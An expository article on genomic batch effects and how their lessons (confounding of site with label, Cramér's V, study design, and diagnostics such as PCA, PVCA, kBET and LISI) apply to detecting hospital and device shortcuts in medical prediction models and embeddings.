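# Lessons from genomic batch effects for finding spurious site and device signals in models

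## Batch effects in genomics and shortcuts in models

A batch effect is a systematic difference between groups of measurements that comes from where, when or with what equipment people took them, and has nothing to do with what they were studying. Genomics researchers have struggled with batch effects since laboratories began to measure thousands of genes at once. From two decades of failed diagnostic tests and retracted papers, they have learned a good deal about how to find and remove these effects, and how removal can go wrong. Predictive models in medicine have the same problem. A model trained on scans from several hospitals can learn to recognise which hospital a scan came from, and where one hospital treats far more cases of the disease than another, that alone gives respectable accuracy.

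### Batches and what they do to a measurement

A high-throughput measurement records thousands of quantities, called features, from one sample in a single run. A gene expression microarray, for example, is a chip that measures how active each of thousands of genes is in a piece of tissue. Each sample also has a label, such as diseased or healthy, which is what the researchers want to explain or predict.

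Omics instruments measure an intensity, which analysts use as a stand-in for the concentration of a molecule. The review *Assessing and mitigating batch effects in large-scale omics studies* traces batch effects to this step. Write the intensity as I = f(C), where C is the concentration. Analysts treat f as fixed, but it changes with the reagents, the machine and the operator, so two identical samples can give different readings. A batch is a group of samples processed under the same technical conditions, such as the same laboratory, day, reagent lot or scanner. The review cites a clinical trial in which a new RNA-extraction solution shifted a gene-based risk score, causing 162 patients to be misclassified, 28 of whom received incorrect or unnecessary chemotherapy.

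Laboratories rarely record every condition that matters. Parker, Corrada Bravo and Leek (2014), in *Removing batch effects for prediction problems with frozen surrogate variable analysis*, list possible causes of batch effects ranging from the technician to the day's temperature and ozone level, and note that the processing date is the proxy researchers most often have. Batch effects can also arise when a study uses only one machine. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, which concerns a technique that combines light and sound to image tissue, states that sensor wear, software updates and maintenance can all change a single device over time. If a study enrols its patients first and its healthy volunteers later, any such drift correlates with the label.

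### The bladder cancer samples

A widely used set of bladder tissue samples shows how persistent these traces are. Its documentation, *Bladder data upload*, lists 57 samples in five batches, with 22,283 expression readings per sample. Three batches each contain a single type of sample (cancers, healthy controls or biopsies), and the other two are mixed. The original researchers compared superficial tumours with and without carcinoma in situ, an early flat cancer, in the surrounding tissue. Their expression data separated the two kinds of tumour, but the two kinds also had largely different processing dates, so the separation could have come from either the tumour type or the processing date.

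The eight healthy samples, processed on two dates, are clearer evidence of a batch effect because no tumour could explain the differences between them. The raw readings varied from chip to chip, as they usually do, and a standard normalisation made their overall distributions similar. A clustering algorithm, which groups samples by their similarity across all genes, still split the eight perfectly by date, and hundreds of individual genes still showed a visible offset between the two dates. Eight samples are weak evidence on their own, but a survey of nine data sets found batch effects in every one.

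Normalisation missed this because it adjusts whole samples. Suppose a chip measures four genes, whose readings in healthy tissue on Monday are 4, 6, 8 and 10. On Tuesday a new reagent lot raises the first gene by 2 and lowers the second by 2, so the same tissue gives 6, 4, 8 and 10. Quantile normalisation, the method in the bladder example, forces every sample to have the same distribution of values. These two samples already contain the same set of values, so it changes nothing, and the first two genes still distinguish Monday from Tuesday perfectly.

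In general, a reading is the true level plus a shift common to the whole sample and a shift specific to that gene in that batch. Normalisation corrects for the common shift. Removing the gene-specific shift requires a separate estimate for each gene in each batch, which batch corrections such as ComBat provide.

Batch effects also occur in pathology images. Laboratories stain tissue slides before scanning them, and the colours vary, though software can normalise them. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, trained a network to identify which institution had submitted a slide to The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection. They measured its performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen slide from a given site gets a higher score for that site than a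 slide from elsewhere; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Before normalisation, the average AUROC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998, depending on the cancer. Afterwards, it stayed above 0.85 for every method and every cancer they tried. Normalisation had evened out some of the colour but left the texture almost unchanged. Howard and colleagues call the pattern that identifies an institution its site signature, and they explicitly link the term to genomic batch effects. They include in it real differences between the patients of different hospitals as well as technical differences, which matters when trying to remove it.

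### Confounding, and two hospitals

A batch effect on its own mostly adds noise. The serious damage comes from confounding, where batch and label are correlated. Soneson, Gerster and Delorenzi (2014) give an example in *Batch Effect Confounding Leads to Strong Bias in Performance Estimates*. If every stage III patient in a cancer study is a woman and every stage II patient is a man, researchers cannot use the data to separate the effects of stage and sex. Confounding can also be partial, as when one sex is more common in one stage.

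In their simulation, they randomly assigned real gene expression profiles to two groups, so the labels were meaningless, and added a batch effect. They then trained classifiers and estimated the error by cross-validation, the usual procedure of holding out one part of the data at a time, training on the rest and testing on the held-out part. When each group was confined to its own batch, the estimated error was zero, but the classifiers were wrong about half the time on new data. When the groups were spread evenly across the batches, the estimate was close to the true error, even though the batch effect was still there.

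In a medical imaging example of the same problem, hospital A supplies 100 scans, 80 of them from diseased patients, and hospital B supplies 100 scans, 20 of them from diseased patients. A model that detects only which hospital a scan came from calls every scan from A diseased and every scan from B healthy. It is right about 80 scans from each hospital, so its accuracy is 80%. But it has learned nothing about the disease, and it gives every patient within a hospital the same answer.

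Testing on a held-out random fifth of the scans would not expose it, because those scans come from the same two hospitals in the same proportions. Whalen, Schreiber and Noble (2022) explain in *Navigating the pitfalls of applying machine learning in genomics* that when training and test sets both mix all the batches, the test score will be much higher than the score on a new batch. If the two hospitals swapped patient populations but kept their scanners, the model's accuracy would fall to 20%.

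A model may ignore a genuine sign of disease even when the scans contain one. Suppose 75% of diseased patients in both hospitals show some shadow on the scan, and 25% of healthy ones do. In hospital A, the odds of disease are 4 to 1 before looking at the image. The shadow multiplies the odds by 3, to 12 to 1, and its absence divides them by 3, to 4 to 3, so disease is more likely either way. In hospital B, the odds start at 1 to 4 and reach only 3 to 4 with the shadow, so the patient is more likely to be healthy either way. The most accurate yes-or-no rule for these 200 scans therefore ignores the shadow. A model that outputs probabilities would still use it, since its estimate in hospital A would be 92% with the shadow and 57% without. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) describes shortcut learning in the same terms, as a model learning a different starting probability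 for each group and being overconfident in one and underconfident in the other.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. They describe a real case like that of the two hospitals. A model detected pneumonia in X-rays from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital system almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and used the hospital's pneumonia rate to predict the diagnosis. The token is a shortcut feature, or proxy feature, because the model relies on it even though it predicts the label in the collected data only through confounding.

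### Site signatures in embeddings

A person can at least see a metal token, but many current medical models start from embeddings, which are much harder to inspect. An embedding is a list of numbers that a foundation model produces to represent an input. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) introduced the term foundation model for a model that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks. A hospital can train a small classifier on embeddings with far fewer patients than it would otherwise need.

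*Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (Tao, Baker and colleagues, 2026) also found site signatures in the embeddings of two foundation models for functional brain scans, BrainLM and SwiFT. On ADHD-200, a collection of scans from nine sites, simple classifiers identified the site from the embedding with 85 to 94% accuracy, and the diagnosis with 65 to 71%. The Peking site scanned its subjects in three batches with identical scanners and settings, but the third batch still formed a distinct cluster, much as the healthy bladder samples did.

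Tao and colleagues then built the confounded case on purpose, from SwiFT's embeddings of two of the sites:

| Scans in the data | What the classifier had to tell apart | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Peking 1, all subjects | Diagnosis | 77% |
| KKI, all subjects | Diagnosis | 72% |
| Both sites, all subjects | Diagnosis | 61% |
| Healthy from Peking 1, patients from KKI | Diagnosis and site together | 100% |
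| Patients from Peking 1, healthy from KKI | Diagnosis and site together | 100% |
| Healthy subjects only, both sites | Site | 100% |

In the last row, nobody is ill and the classifier still separates the sites perfectly, so a perfect score in the two confounded rows above is no evidence that it has learned anything about ADHD. Pathology models have a similar problem. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the embeddings of current models predict the medical centre with high accuracy, so more capable encoders have not removed the problem.

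### Explaining and predicting

The two fields correspond closely. *Supervised Contrastive Learning of Environment-Invariant Representations* (2025) explicitly describes the hospital-specific correlations that mislead models as the kind that experimental biology calls batch effects. A hospital or scanner corresponds to a batch, and a model feature, such as one number in an embedding, corresponds to a gene. A shortcut corresponds to a false discovery, in which a gene appears to differ between sick and healthy people because the laboratory processed their samples on different days.

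The purposes differ, however. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, distinguishes explanatory modelling, which tests causal hypotheses, from predictive modelling, which forecasts new observations. Prediction needs only an association, and a model with the wrong causes can forecast better than the correct one. By that standard, the metal token is a good predictor until the scans come from somewhere else. Shmueli puts bioinformatics among the predictive fields, and genomics has produced many classifiers. But most batch corrections were developed for studies that take samples with known labels and test each gene for a difference between the groups.

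A model that combines many features can detect a batch effect too faint to show up in tests of single features. Suppose each of 400 features differs between hospitals A and B by a fifth of a standard deviation, independently of the others. With 100 scans from each hospital, a test on one feature would on average fall short of statistical significance (an expected z of 1.4, against the usual threshold of 1.96), and guessing the hospital from that feature would succeed 54% of the time. A model that added up all 400 with the right weights would separate the hospitals by 0.2 × √400 = 4 standard deviations and name the correct one about 98% of the time. Real features are correlated and a model has to estimate its weights, so the actual accuracy would be lower, but a model can still easily identify the hospital from data in which a feature-by-feature check finds almost nothing. A false discovery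 in genomics is also easier to deal with once found, because it is one gene in a list and another laboratory can measure that gene again, whereas a shortcut may be spread thinly over every weight in the model.

Parker and colleagues add two practical differences between population studies and prediction. A correction for a population study can use the labels, because the researchers know who is ill, whereas in prediction the label is unknown. New patients also arrive one at a time, each with an unknown batch value, so there may be no group of similar samples to estimate an adjustment from. A method that works well on a finished data set may therefore be unusable in a clinic that receives a single scan from a new hospital.

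An audit therefore begins by measuring how closely site and label are associated in the study design, before anyone trains a model. The auditor then searches the data and embeddings for site signatures and separately tests whether the model's predictions depend on them, since a signature can be present without the model using it. The auditor corrects the data only after these steps, and then checks the corrected data, because a correction can create a false signal or erase a real one.

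## Checking how far site and label are entangled before training

The first check on a model's training data requires no images and no model, only a table that counts how many cases of each label came from each site. For the two hospitals described earlier, the table looks like this:

| | Diseased | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Hospital B | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

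### Measuring the association with Cramér's V

Cramér's V condenses such a table into one number. It is 0 when site and label are independent and 1 when they are completely confounded, so that knowing the site is enough to know the label. The calculation starts from the count that each cell would have under independence, E = row total × column total / n, where n is the number of cases. It compares these with the observed counts O:

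χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

V = √( χ² / (n × (k − 1)) )

k is the number of rows or the number of columns, whichever is smaller. In the example, every expected count is 100 × 100 / 200 = 50, and every observed count differs from it by 30. That gives χ² = 4 × 30² / 50 = 72 and V = √(72 / 200) = 0.6. When the row and column totals both split evenly, as they do here, a model that predicts the label from the hospital alone has an accuracy of (1 + V) / 2, which gives the 80% found earlier.

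Cramér's V can understate how entangled site and label are when the disease is rare. Suppose hospital A has 100 diseased patients among 1,000 and hospital B has 10 among 1,000. V is only 0.20, but a patient at A is ten times as likely to be ill, and ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUROC of 0.72. It therefore helps to calculate the AUROC of a predictor that uses only the site, alongside V.

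V can also be high when site and label are unrelated. With 200 scans spread over 20 hospitals, chance alone produces a V of about 0.31. To estimate the chance level for a particular table, the auditor can shuffle the labels many times and recalculate V each time. Defining batches too narrowly also inflates V, and if every scan has its own date, V between date and label is 1 whatever the study design. Batches are best divided where conditions plausibly changed, such as at each service of a scanner. The auditor should repeat the calculation for every recorded factor (device, operator, month), because a study with labels balanced across hospitals may still have scanned all its patients on the newer machine.

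### Why no correction works when V is 1

Suppose hospital A has only diseased patients, hospital B has only healthy ones, and some feature of the scan averages 10 units higher at A. If d is the effect of the disease on this feature and s is the effect of the site, the data establish only that d + s = 10, because every scan from A contains both effects and every scan from B contains neither. Irizarry (2015), in *Is it species or is it batch?*, gives the same argument for gene expression and points out that estimates of 7 and 3 fit exactly as well as 3 and 7. So do 0 and 10, or 15 and −5. More scans from the same two hospitals would make the estimate of 10 more precise but leave the split between disease and site as uncertain as before.

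A batch correction still has to divide the difference between site and disease. If it subtracts each hospital's average, it assigns all 10 units to the site and deletes whatever the disease contributed. Protecting the label does not help, because the labels and sites match exactly. Irizarry recalls that he and his colleagues warned in 2010 that neither ComBat nor any other existing method could rescue a perfectly confounded study. A more flexible model has the same problem, since no scan in the data could provide evidence against either explanation.

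If hospital A also has some healthy patients, s and d can be separated. The difference in the feature between healthy patients at A and healthy patients at B is s, and the difference between diseased and healthy patients within A is d. This assumes that the disease shifts the feature by the same amount at both hospitals.

Between these extremes, V indicates how much information is left. For a label with two values, in a simple model where the two effects add up, n cases give the same precision on d after adjustment for site as n × (1 − V²) cases from a perfectly balanced study. The 200 scans with V = 0.6 are therefore equivalent to 128 balanced ones, which is a tolerable loss when estimating the effect of the disease. But a predictive model does not necessarily adjust for site, so experiments are needed to find how high V can go before a model starts relying on site.

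### The ovarian cancer test

Genomics and neighbouring fields learned this through public failures. In 2002 Petricoin and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that a blood test could detect ovarian cancer. A mass spectrometer sorted the molecules in a serum sample by mass-to-charge ratio, and an algorithm looked for a pattern in the resulting spectrum. The test appeared to be nearly 100% sensitive and specific. According to *Lessons from controversy* (2005), there were plans to sell it by early 2004.

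In a data set behind the test, diagnosis and processing group coincided completely. Of its 15,154 features, 51.7% differed between processing groups, and the same 51.7% differed between diagnoses, because both comparisons divided the samples in the same way.

The developers had put their spectra online, so outsiders could check them. Baggerly, Coombes and Morris (2007) report in *Bias, Randomization, and Ovarian Proteomic Data* that, in the third released data set, the readings at two mass-to-charge values, 2.79 and 245.2, separated cancers from controls perfectly. A value of 2.79 is far too low even for a single amino acid, and the instrument records little but noise in that region. Perfect separation there suggests that the laboratory had treated the two groups of samples differently, and if so, the difference would probably affect the rest of the spectrum too.

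Another team had appeared to replicate the result, reporting that 18 values chosen on the second data set also separated cancers from controls in the third. But Baggerly and colleagues separated the third set almost perfectly with 18 values picked at random. Worse, 13 of the 18 original values had changed direction, so a reading that was higher in cancers in one set was higher in controls in the other. *Signal in noise* (2005), from the same group, describes the pattern as biologically implausible and reports that the method, properly applied, did not classify the data accurately.

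The developers then pointed to newer, high-resolution data. For these data, the laboratory had run all the controls before all the cancers, and a machine breakdown had mainly affected the later spectra. The developers answered that they had planned this order deliberately and had never claimed to randomise it. Planning the order did not improve the design because, as Baggerly and colleagues replied, a claim of 100% accuracy has meaning only if the study balanced or randomised known sources of variation such as run order. After objections to the test, the US Food and Drug Administration blocked its use pending further validation.

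### Gene expression in two populations

In 2007 Spielman and colleagues reported that 1,097 of 4,197 genes, about 26%, were active at different levels in people of European and Asian descent. Akey, Biswas and colleagues (2007), in *On the design and analysis of gene expression studies in human populations*, reanalysed the data with a less conservative method and estimated that at least 78% of the genes differed. They thought this was implausibly high, because they had recently estimated 17% for Europeans and Africans. Their earlier study was smaller, but its size did not account for the gap. Random subsets of the Spielman data with eight people per group, as in the earlier study, still gave 43% on average.

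The explanation they proposed came from the raw data files, whose headers contain the date of each measurement. *Confounding*, a page of teaching material on genomics, tabulates these dates by year:

| Year of processing | European samples | Asian samples |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 32 | 0 |
| 2003 | 54 | 0 |
| 2004 | 13 | 0 |
| 2005 | 3 | 80 |
| 2006 | 0 | 2 |

V for this table is 0.97. By the formula above, the 184 samples provide about as much information as 12 balanced ones. All of that information comes from 2005, which has three European samples and 80 Asian ones.

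Akey and colleagues estimated that 94% of genes differed between processing years. When they controlled for year, the estimated share that differed between populations fell from 78% to zero. Year and population were so closely tied that correcting for one removes nearly all of the other, so the zero does not mean the populations are alike. Akey and colleagues did not claim that every reported difference was technical.

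Their most informative comparison used only the Europeans, among whom 79% of genes differed between processing years. Batches can be compared within one label even when V is 1, if the label occurs in at least two batches. This comparison cannot separate how much of the observed difference between labels comes from batch and how much from label, but it shows whether batch effects are large enough to produce a difference of that size.

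Spielman and Cheung conceded in their reply that the randomisation described in their paper had not happened. The European cell lines grown alongside the Asian ones were not the ones used in the comparison. They still stood by their conclusions, citing another group's published study and other results in their own paper. For the genes under the strongest genetic control, they had traced most of the difference in expression to how common particular DNA variants were in each population. This is a better kind of defence than a statistical correction because it uses evidence from outside the confounded comparison. Akey and colleagues were less convinced, because any variant that is more common in one batch will also correlate with the batch effect.

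### Mouse and human tissues

The third case is less settled. *Comparison of the transcriptional landscapes between human and mouse tissues* (2014), by Lin and colleagues, reported that many sets of genes behaved more alike in different tissues of one species than in the same tissue of the two species. A mouse liver would then resemble a mouse kidney more than a human liver, which would make the mouse a poorer model for human disease. Irizarry describes an earlier paper, from 2005, that reached a similar conclusion after measuring the two species on different types of microarray. Later work attributed that result to the arrays.

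Lin and colleagues knew that earlier data came from different laboratories, so they collected new samples from the same 13 tissues in humans and mice, in one laboratory with one protocol. Gilad and Mizrahi-Man asked them for the file names and reconstructed the sequencing plan from the machine, run and lane identifiers inside the files (*A reanalysis of mouse ENCODE comparative gene expression data*, 2015). The laboratory had sequenced the samples in five batches, two with only human samples, two with only mouse samples and one with both.

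Gilad and Mizrahi-Man reproduced the grouping by species without a batch correction, but after they applied ComBat, the samples grouped mainly by tissue. They acknowledged that the correction had also removed most of any real species effect, and they called the original conclusions "unwarranted, not wrong". Later accounts have overstated the result. For example, *Assessing and mitigating batch effects in large-scale omics studies* states that batch effects were responsible for the reported species differences and cites the regrouping after correction. The regrouping cannot support that claim, because ComBat would have grouped the samples in much the same way even if the species effect had been entirely real.

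Lin responded by repeating a small version of the experiment with a new sequencing plan that did not confound species with lane or instrument. According to Irizarry, the samples still grouped by species, so lanes and instruments did not explain the grouping. The blogger rmflight, in *mouse human transcriptomics and batch effects*, thought the new plan was much more reasonable and noticed that the tissues also appeared to line up across species after setting aside the main difference between the species.

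But new sequencing could only fix problems introduced during sequencing. The human and mouse samples had also been handled differently before then, and apart from the ovaries and testes, the human tissues came from males and the mouse tissues from females. The biological question also has no single answer, because the grouping depends on which genes one compares. The lesson for an auditor is that site and label can be entangled at several stages, and balancing them at one stage doesn't balance them at the others.

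### Designs that keep site and label apart

The direct remedy is to spread the labels evenly over the batches, which statisticians call blocking. Bioconductor, a project that distributes genomics software, recommends blocking together with randomisation in its teaching slides. It adds that processing everything in one batch is even better but not always feasible. Batch effects remain after blocking, but they can be separated from the label, so a later analysis can account for them.

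The main drawback of mixing both groups in each laboratory run is delay, because samples from both must be in the freezer before the first run. Hospitals cannot choose which patients arrive, so imaging studies can instead recruit healthy volunteers at every site that recruits patients and alternate the two groups on the same scanner. This slows recruitment, and a specialist centre that sees only severe cases adds little to the comparison unless it can recruit its own controls.

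Randomising the order covers causes that nobody thought of, but in small studies it often leaves some imbalance. If a laboratory randomly divides 30 cases and 30 controls into two batches of 30, about one time in 14 a batch will contain 19 or more of the cases, and V will be at least 0.27. Randomising cases and controls separately balances the label across batches, but does not do the same for age, sex or anything else that differs between the groups.

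Carry, Vigers and colleagues (2023) account for those other variables in *Propensity scores as a novel method to guide sample allocation*. A propensity score is normally the probability that a patient receives a treatment, given the patient's characteristics. They instead calculate the probability that a sample lands in a particular batch, which condenses all the sample's characteristics into one number. Their algorithm then searches the possible allocations for the one whose batches have the most similar average scores.

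They tested this on real expression data from 30 cases and 30 controls who differed in age and in HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar. They added artificial batch effects and recorded the largest error in the estimated case-control difference among 10,000 genes. This error averaged 0.306 with simple randomisation, 0.281 with stratified randomisation and 0.172 with their method. Correcting the data with ComBat barely changed these figures, to 0.316, 0.274 and 0.176, so the error for the worst-affected gene depended much more on how samples were allocated than on whether the data were corrected afterwards.

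The propensity method's advantage was smaller for one gene that really does vary with age. Under simple randomisation, ComBat cut the average error in that gene's age effect by about 70%, which brought it fairly close to the propensity method. The propensity method also requires investigators to know every relevant characteristic before they allocate samples, so it can't be used for patients who arrive one at a time.

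When the labels cannot be spread across batches, a laboratory can measure the same reference sample in every batch. In the fully confounded example, suppose the reference sample reads 3 units higher at A than at B. It is the same material, so the 3 units must be the site effect, which leaves 7 for the disease. *Assessing and mitigating batch effects in large-scale omics studies* describes a ratio method that works this way, dividing each reading by the reference reading from the same batch, and reports that it is effective even under complete confounding.

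This is consistent with the argument about V = 1, because the reference adds a measurement instead of reanalyzing the existing data. Researchers have to plan for the reference before the study begins, reserve places for it in every batch, and keep a stable stock of material. The approach also relies on each batch shifting the reference and the patient samples equally. In imaging, the reference could be a test object (a phantom) or volunteers who travel between scanners. A phantom is cheaper but has no anatomy, and neither option captures differences between the patients of two hospitals.

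The easiest step is to record the date, operator, device and reagent lot of every measurement. *Assessing and mitigating batch effects in large-scale omics studies* recommends recording as many technical factors as possible, because it considers full randomisation almost impossible in practice and confounding inevitable in long-running and multi-centre studies. Without these records nobody can calculate V, though keeping them does not remove the confounding. In both the population study and the mouse study, outsiders could reconstruct the design only because the instruments had written dates or machine identifiers into the files. Medical image files usually have similar information in their headers, but software that strips the headers to protect patients' privacy may also remove what an auditor needs.

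### When the data already exist

Most people who audit a model had no say in how the data were collected, but if every site has some cases of each label, they can discard cases until the proportions match. Hospitals A and B each have 20 scans in their smaller group, so keeping 20 scans of each label from each hospital brings V to 0 and leaves 80 of the 200. Making the disease share 80% in both hospitals would leave 125 scans, but only 25 of those would be healthy, and the 125 would give no more precise an estimate of the disease's effect than the 80.

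Subsampling discards more information than adjusting for site, which preserves the equivalent of 128 balanced scans. However, its protection does not depend on the adjustment being correct, and it produces a training set in which site no longer predicts the label. It does not protect against unrecorded confounders. In the population study, subsampling would mean discarding every year except 2005 and comparing 80 people with three. When V = 1, subsampling leaves no data.

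The alternative is to collect data for the missing cells of the table. In *dealing with counfounded effects in experiment design*, Thomson asked other genomics researchers whether repeating a small subset of his study would be enough. His batches were completely confounded with treatment time, and he still had the original tissue but could not afford to run the whole study again.

In principle, a small subset of patients whose labels are uncommon at their site can help a lot in separating the effects of site and disease. Suppose a dataset has 100 diseased patients from hospital A and 100 healthy ones from hospital B, and we add ten healthy patients from A and ten diseased patients from B. The table below compares the options, using the same formula as before.

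| Data set | Scans | V | Balanced scans with equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example, adjusted for site | 200 | 0.6 | 128 |
| Original example, cut to 20 per cell | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Fully confounded example | 200 | 1 | 0 |
| Fully confounded example plus 20 new scans | 220 | 0.82 | 73 |

Without the 20 new scans, the effects of hospital and diagnosis could not be separated. With them, the data set is as informative for this purpose as 73 balanced scans. But V is still 0.82, so learning to recognize the hospital would help a model trained on all 220 scans almost as much as before. The new scans may be more useful as a test set, because a model that relies on the hospital would get their diagnoses wrong.

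The new scans also have to be taken under the same conditions as the old ones. If hospital A has replaced its scanner or updated the software since the first scans, its ten healthy patients form a new batch, and the original cell is still empty. With stored tissue, a laboratory can rerun some old samples of both labels together in a new batch and use the repeated samples to link that batch to the old ones. Hospitals can't do the same with patients whose disease has progressed or been cured, because a new scan would also reflect the change in disease.

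## Finding site and device traces in data and embeddings

A table of sites and labels shows whether a batch effect could be mistaken for a sign of disease. It cannot show whether the sites left a trace in the data, because it contains no measurements. To check for a trace, an auditor needs the images or embeddings and a record of where each came from. The diagnostics developed in genomics work on any table of numbers with one row per sample, so they apply to embeddings as well as to gene measurements. They range from a plot that takes minutes to draw to a model trained to recognise the site.

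### Plots coloured by site

The quickest check is to arrange the samples by overall similarity, without using site or label, and then colour them by site. The clustering of the healthy bladder samples was one such check. For embeddings, researchers often use t-SNE, an algorithm that places samples on a flat map so that similar ones tend to sit close together. Colouring the map again by label shows whether the samples group more by site or by label.

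de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, drew such maps for 2,000 small patches of tissue images from five medical centres. Most models' maps clustered more clearly by centre than by cancer type. For one model, Phikon-v2, a patch's position on the map was enough to identify its centre almost perfectly.

*Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo, 2025) measures clustering by site with the silhouette score, which is less subjective than judging a map by eye. The score compares each sample's average distance to other samples from its own site with its average distance to samples from the nearest other site. A score near 0 means that the sites overlap, and a score near 1 means that they form separate clusters. On skin tumour slides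 from two Spanish hospitals, eight models scored between 0.03 and 0.69.

The score needs no disease labels, which helps when an auditor has only the images and their origin. But t-SNE preserves neighbours better than distances, so a score calculated on its map depends partly on arbitrary features of the layout. Any two-dimensional map can also hide a trace in the dimensions it leaves out.

### Principal components and single features

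Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the samples differ most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they differ most, and so on. The auditor calculates the share of variation along each direction that site explains (R², from 0 to 1), and does the same for the label. If site explains more than the label does along the first few directions, the largest differences in the data are probably technical.

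Testing each feature separately gives more detail. An F-test compares how much a feature's average varies between batches with how much the feature varies within them. The auditor then counts the features whose batch averages differ by more than chance would explain.

The survey of nine genomic data sets mentioned earlier, from 2010, used both methods. It took the processing date or processing group as a stand-in for batch and examined the first five components of each data set. The R² columns give the highest value among those five:

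| Data set | Features associated with batch | R² with batch | R² with outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bladder cancer, gene expression | 50.5% | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| European and Asian populations, gene expression | 73.7% | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Ovarian cancer blood test, mass spectrometry | 51.7% | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| HapMap reference populations, DNA copy number | 99.5% | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| Bipolar disorder, DNA copy number | 83.8% | 0.55 | 0.14 |
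| Ovarian tumours, gene expression (Affymetrix) | 83.8% | 0.37 | not available |
| Ovarian tumours, gene expression (Agilent) | 62.8% | 0.25 | not available |
| Ovarian tumours, DNA methylation | 78.6% | 0.38 | not available |
| 1000 Genomes Project, DNA sequencing | 32.1% | 0.85 | 0.21 |

Between 32.1% and 99.5% of features were associated with batch. In four of the six data sets with a recorded outcome, the top components followed batch more closely than outcome. In the blood test data, they followed both equally because diagnosis and processing group coincided completely. In the bladder data, they followed outcome more closely, but outcome was correlated with the processing date.

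The percentages do not measure the size of the batch effects, because a test detects smaller differences as the number of samples grows. In the earlier example with 400 faint features, a typical feature is not significant with 100 scans from each hospital, but its expected z would be 4.5 with 1,000 from each. An auditor should therefore report the size of the differences along with the count.

Principal components can reveal traces of conditions that nobody recorded. In the sequencing data, 32% of features were associated with the date and 17% with the outcome, but 73% were associated with the second principal component. Some condition other than the date or outcome probably caused much of that pattern.

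An analysis can also miss a batch effect by looking at too few components. Büttner, Miao and Theis (2018) tried several corrections on two replicate samples of mouse stem cells. After one of them, a plot of the first two components no longer showed the batch effect, but the next 13 components all still correlated significantly with batch.

### Shares of variance

Principal variance component analysis (PVCA) estimates a single share of variance for each factor across the leading components. It divides each component's variance among batch, label and a remainder, then averages each factor's shares, weighting each component by the variance it carries. For example, if the first component carries 40% of the total variance and batch explains half of it, while the second carries 10% and batch explains 90% of that, then batch accounts for (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9) / 0.5 = 58% of the variance in the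 two components.

PERMANOVA (permutational multivariate analysis of variance) uses the distances between samples. It splits the sum of squared distances into within-site and between-site parts, then shuffles the site labels many times to see how often chance alone produces a between-site part as large as the one observed. It does not assume that the data are normally distributed. However, it can give a significant result when two sites have the same average and differ only in spread, especially if one site has many more samples.

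Site can explain little of the variance and still be easy to detect. If a direction with 1% of the total variance separates two hospitals perfectly, site accounts for about 1% of the variance, but a classifier could identify the hospital every time. When site and label are confounded, their shares can also depend on the software, because some programs assign all the variance that either factor could explain to whichever one the user entered first.

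A batch effect may also differ between labels. Lütge, Zyprych-Walczak and colleagues (2021), in *CellMixS*, divided each gene's variance among batch, cell type and their interaction. In some data sets batch shifted all cell types similarly, and in others the shift depended heavily on cell type. A scanner could likewise change images of diseased tissue more than images of healthy tissue, so the division of variance should include an interaction between site and label.

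### Mixing scores from single-cell genomics

Single-cell studies measure gene activity in thousands of individual cells, and researchers often merge data from many laboratories. To check how well the batches have mixed, they look at each cell's nearest neighbours, the cells with the most similar measurements. If the batches are well mixed, each batch's share of the neighbours should match its share of the whole data set.

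kBET, which Büttner and colleagues developed, applies a chi-squared test to the neighbours of randomly chosen cells and reports the share of tests that reject good mixing. LISI, the local inverse Simpson index, estimates the effective number of batches around each cell as 1 / Σp², where p is each batch's share of the neighbours. (In practice it gives closer neighbours more weight.) For two hospitals with equal numbers of scans and ten neighbours per scan, the results look like this:

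| Neighbours from A and B | χ² | kBET test at the 5% level | LISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 0 | not rejected | 2.00 |
| 7 and 3 | 1.6 | not rejected | 1.72 |
| 9 and 1 | 6.4 | rejected | 1.22 |
| 10 and 0 | 10 | rejected | 1.00 |

kBET's results depend heavily on neighbourhood size. The test rarely rejects anything when neighbourhoods are very small, and once they contain more cells than a batch does, every neighbourhood starts to resemble the whole data set. Büttner and colleagues therefore use the size that gives the highest rejection rate.

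Evaluations of these scores disagree. Büttner and colleagues found kBET the most sensitive of three measures on simulated data. Laiho, Laitinen and colleagues (2026), in *Development and comparison of evaluation metrics for batch correction reveals performance differences*, blended corrected and uncorrected data in eleven proportions and checked whether each score tracked the remaining batch effect. In one pancreas dataset, kBET stayed near its maximum throughout, and its rank correlation with the remaining batch effect was only about 0.3. A simple ratio of distances between batches to distances within them reached 0.99.

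Both findings can be right. Each kBET test has only two outcomes, so the score is sensitive to faint batch effects but cannot distinguish strong ones from very strong ones. Lütge and colleagues saw a similar ceiling effect in most scores that use only a cell's neighbours. None of the three comparisons is neutral, because each group gave a high ranking to a score it had developed or adapted.

Lütge and colleagues also used a negative control that any auditor can copy. They shuffled the batch labels, which should bring every score to its value for perfect mixing. Most scores responded as expected, but the silhouette score barely changed on a data set with a moderate batch effect, so it had hardly detected the effect before the shuffle.

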